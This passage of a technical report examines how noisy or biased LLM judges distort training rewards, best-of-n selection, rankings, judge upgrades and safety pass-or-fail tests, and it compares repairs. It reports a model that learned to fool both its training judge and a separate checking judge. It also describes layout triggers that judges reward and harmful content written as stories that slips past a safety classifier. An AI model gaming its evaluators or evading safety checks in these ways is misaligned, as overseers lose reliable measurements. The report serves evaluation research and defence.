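These experiments vary how often an evaluator is wrong and on which answers. There is little direct evidence on inconsistent judges. The closest experiment is in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used different judging procedures to train two models, of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the results.

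Replacing true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 made the judges' decisions more repeatable in seven of eight settings. Models trained with the ratings also scored higher than models trained with the verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, they scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, even though the ratings were less accurate than the verdicts. Most improvements were small, such as from 0.261 to 0.269 on one medical benchmark.

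Something other than greater repeatability may explain the gain. Ratings also produced fewer ties, and GRPO gets no learning signal from a group whose answers all earn the same reward. The final grader was also an LLM judge, so some of the gain could reflect preferences it shared with the judge used in training.

*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) compared an LLM judge with a reward model trained for the task. Models trained on the LLM judge's scores averaged 51.5%, against 54.9% for those trained on the reward model's scores. The paper suggests that noisy scores are one reason for the gap, but the two evaluators had also learned to recognise different things.

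Detailed accounts of how developers validate such judges are scarce. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report, describes a check made before training. The developer scores several answers to each prompt in a fixed sample, and scores each answer repeatedly. If repeated scores for one answer vary as much as scores for different answers, the reward is mostly noise. This check can find random reversals but not systematic ones. For example, a judge that always adds 0.5 for a certain layout would pass, because its scores are stable and well separated. The developer also uses expert-written rubrics and human comparisons, which are better suited to finding systematic faults.

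### Choosing the best of several drafts

A developer can also use a judge without further training, by generating several drafts and keeping the one with the highest score. Noise in the judge's scores reduces the benefit of this but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the drafts' quality and the judge's random noise are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts is then, on average, about 1.25 standard deviations better than an average draft, compared with 1.77 for a perfect judge.

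A layout bonus can make selection worse than useless. Suppose 5% of drafts use the layout from the earlier example, and the rest are all equally good. The drafts with the layout are 0.3 points worse but score 0.2 points higher, so one of them wins whenever there is one in the set. With n drafts, the chance of this is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 5% for one draft, 56% for 16 and 96% for 64. Generating more drafts lowers the expected quality of the result.

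### Rankings and measured effects

On a leaderboard, random reversals make close systems harder to separate. If system X truly wins 60% of comparisons with Y, random reversals at r = 0.2 lower the measured rate to 56%, and 500 prompts are still enough to distinguish that from 50%. If X wins 52%, the measured rate falls to 51.2%, and confirming the lead at two standard errors takes about 7,000 prompts, compared with 2,500 without reversals. Judges may also be less reliable on close systems for other reasons. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues found that LLM judges' scores correlated poorly with human judgments when the systems were similar in ability.

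Testing on more prompts doesn't remove a model's systematic advantage. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to fool both the judge used in its training and the separate judge that checked the results. It reached a win rate of 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts.

But judges can disagree about individual answers and still support the same conclusion. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether politically loaded questions change the positions that ten language models take. In one test, two versions of a question used different terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In another, the questions contained opposing political assumptions. Three LLM judges scored each written answer from 1 to 5 according to which side it supported, and the researchers used the median score.

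The researchers then repeated the analysis with each judge alone. Ten models, two tests and three judges gave 60 estimates of the effect. All 60 were statistically significant and positive, meaning that the answers moved towards the side the question suggested. On average, they differed from the estimates based on the median by only 0.09 points.

The judges agreed much less on how often a model changed sides. The table shows the effect of wording for two of the models and the share of question pairs on which the seven open-weight models switched to the side the wording suggested.

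| Scored by | Effect, Mistral Large | Effect, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Changes of side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of three judges | +0.80 | +0.32 | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.84 | +0.13 | 8.4% |
| Command A | +0.76 | +0.33 | 7.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.79 | +0.27 | 20.5% |

Much of this contrast probably arises because subtracting one score from another cancels any constant offset in a judge's scoring. If one judge scores every answer 0.4 points higher than another judge does, the difference between two answers' scores stays the same, but some answers cross the neutral midpoint. A conclusion about an average difference is therefore safer than a count that depends on a threshold.

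Subtraction does not remove every bias. If a judge reacted to the loaded terms themselves when answers repeated them, its scores for the two versions would shift by different amounts. If all three judges did this, all 60 estimates could be wrong in the same way. The human check makes a large error of this kind less likely. Three members of the research team rated 200 answers from open-weight models, and their median ratings correlated at 0.85 with the judges' median. The two medians were on the same side of the scale, or both neutral, for 80.5% of the answers.

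Kirichenko's four measures differed on the sign of an effect, but they measured different features of the text, and the effect measured by the LLM judge was tiny. In *Framing the Narrative*, the judges scored the same property on the same scale, and most of the effects were much larger.

### Replacing the judge

When a team replaces its judge, every score can change even though the answers are the same. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested upgrades to larger versions of Qwen3 and to successive releases of MiniMax M2. They made 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions on three collections of labelled answer pairs.

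After correction for multiple tests, only two improvements were significant, both when Qwen3 grew from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. On LLMBar, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. On another collection, PandaLM, the 32-billion-parameter model was no more accurate than the smallest one (76.9% against 77.9%). The better judges also reversed their verdicts less often when the answers were swapped, but even the newest MiniMax model did so on 14.7% of the LLMBar pairs.

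Two judges can be similarly accurate and still give different verdicts, as happened when Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini. To see how replacing a judge affects a selection, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals. The table shows how many of the proposals in the top 30% differed between versions.

| Change of judge | Change in average score, standard deviations | Top 30% changed | Tied pairs |
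|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (not significant) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Some of these changes probably come from random variation and tie-breaking. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. At most 7% can have scored higher, so tie-breaking must have decided more than three-quarters of its top 30%. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the comments might not have noticed the problem.

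Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each way a new judge's scores can differ from the old one's. If all the scores have moved by the same amount, the team can adjust the scale. If the order has changed, it has to rescore everything, because two proposals with the same old score may now have different ones. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the team should not use it for that task. They suggest testing the new judge with about 200 calls on fixed examples before switching. The choice of examples matters, since Gemma's new version looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on their constructed test set but only 0.11 on the wider pool.

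### Pass-or-fail safety decisions

A systematic error in a judge can decide whether a model passes a safety test, and testing more responses does not remove the error. Suppose a model passes if the judge flags fewer than 5% of its responses, and 7% are harmful. If the judge misses 12% of the harmful responses and raises no false alarms, it flags 6.2% and the model fails. If the model writes the same content as stories and the judge misses 36%, as the HarmBench classifier did, it flags 4.5% and the model passes.

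Training could produce this change in style. If the same judge had supplied the rewards, it would have penalised harmful content less often in stories than in plain answers, pushing the model towards putting harmful content in stories. The final safety test should therefore not depend only on the judge used in training. Replacing the judge between two tests can also change the result, since a model can pass under a more lenient judge without having become safer.

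Random errors also matter more here than in a ranking, because a single verdict can let a harmful response through. Suppose a filter misses a harmful response 2% of the time at random. A user who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting at least one past it. Similarly, a borderline model with a 30% chance of passing a test has a 66% chance of passing at least one of three runs. Testers should fix the number of runs in advance and report every result.

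These are calculations rather than documented cases. The studies above measure judges and trained models, so they can't show how often a company's release decision has depended on a reversed verdict.

### Which repairs work

Most general repairs work better against random reversals than against systematic ones.

| Repair | Random reversals | Systematic reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call and take the majority | Reduces those that vary between runs | Can make them more frequent |
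| Average over the judge's possible verdicts | Reduces those that vary between runs | Leaves most of them |
| Use a panel of different models | Reduces them, up to a limit | Removes only biases that most judges don't share |
| Abstain when the margin is small | Reduces them but gives fewer verdicts | Removes only those from small shifts |
| Have people check a sample | Measures how common they are | Can reveal them if the sample includes them |

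Suppose each call to an automated judge gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, independently of the other calls. The majority of five calls is then wrong only 5.8% of the time. But if a misleading layout raises the error rate of each call to 80%, the majority is wrong 94.2% of the time. Repeating the call makes the majority more likely to match the judge's most common verdict, whether or not that verdict is right.

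Real errors are often far from independent. When Yang and colleagues sampled Qwen3 judges repeatedly on LLMBar, the judges' errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 between samples. Taking the majority verdict of five samples raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

A judge's probabilities for each possible verdict can provide much of the benefit of running the judge repeatedly, but in one call. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the average verdict, weighted by these probabilities, with the most likely verdict. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. One reason is that it can break ties. When Llama-3.1-8B rated answers from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the average was higher for the right answer on 69% of those pairs.

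Averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, helped less when the judge was asked to reason before scoring, because it then put most of its probability on one score. Averaging raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3% without reasoning but only from 69.6% to 72.7% with it. Smaller models usually needed reasoning when they had to choose directly between two answers. The method requires access to the judge's probabilities, and a layout that raises all the likely scores will raise their average too.

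A panel of different models can outvote one judge's peculiarities, as the median did with Llama 4 Scout's high count in *Framing the Narrative*. The benefit depends on how similar the judges' errors are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges from seven model families had φ = 0.391 on one task, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

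The tasks were to judge how two sentences relate, or which explanation fits a story better. The label chosen by the majority of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

| Collection | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. Some items were also hard for people, so ambiguous questions may explain part of the shared error. A panel also has an advantage that the table doesn't show, because nobody can tell which single judge is best without labelled examples.

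*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) suggests making rewards less noisy by choosing judges that often agree. This helps with random disagreement, but the judges may agree because they share a bias. No single model in the study reliably matched the human decision on disputed cases, and the paper recommends sending those cases to people.

Abstention works best when noise makes the margins small. In the margin model with s = 0.4, a judge is wrong 31% of the time on a pair with a true gap of 0.2. If it abstains whenever the measured gap is below 0.4 in either direction, it gives no verdict on 62% of these pairs and is wrong on 18% of the rest. On a pair with a true gap of 1.0, it abstains 7% of the time.

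That rule would usually reject the verdict in the layout example too, since the worse answer leads by only 0.2. If the layout added 1.0 instead of 0.5, the lead would be 0.7 and the wrong verdict would usually pass. In training, a developer can drop the pairs on which the judge abstains. When the judge abstains on a safety decision, someone has to choose between blocking the response and sending it to a person.

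Human checks can find errors that all the judges share, but only if the checks are well designed. Norman and colleagues warn that simple agreement rates overstate how well a judge distinguishes between responses. If 90% of responses are harmless, a judge that calls everything safe agrees with people 90% of the time. Testers should therefore report missed violations and false alarms separately. Human labels can also reflect surface features. Chen and colleagues found that models using only these features of the answers could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, so a judge could match many of those votes for the wrong reason.

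A random sample can also miss a rare pattern. If a trigger appears in 1% of answers, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none. Training may later make that trigger common, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the evaluator's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

Once testers know the triggers, they can retrain the judge to reject them. In one experiment covered by the survey, this reduced the average number of wrongly accepted answers during training from 655 to 42. A new search still found triggers that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

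Replacing the faulty evaluator with a reliable check at regular intervals also helps, but how often this is needed depends on the fault. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a correct check every tenth step mostly prevented accuracy from levelling off early. Preventing collapse required a correct check every second step, and even then the models usually kept using the trigger alongside correct reasoning.
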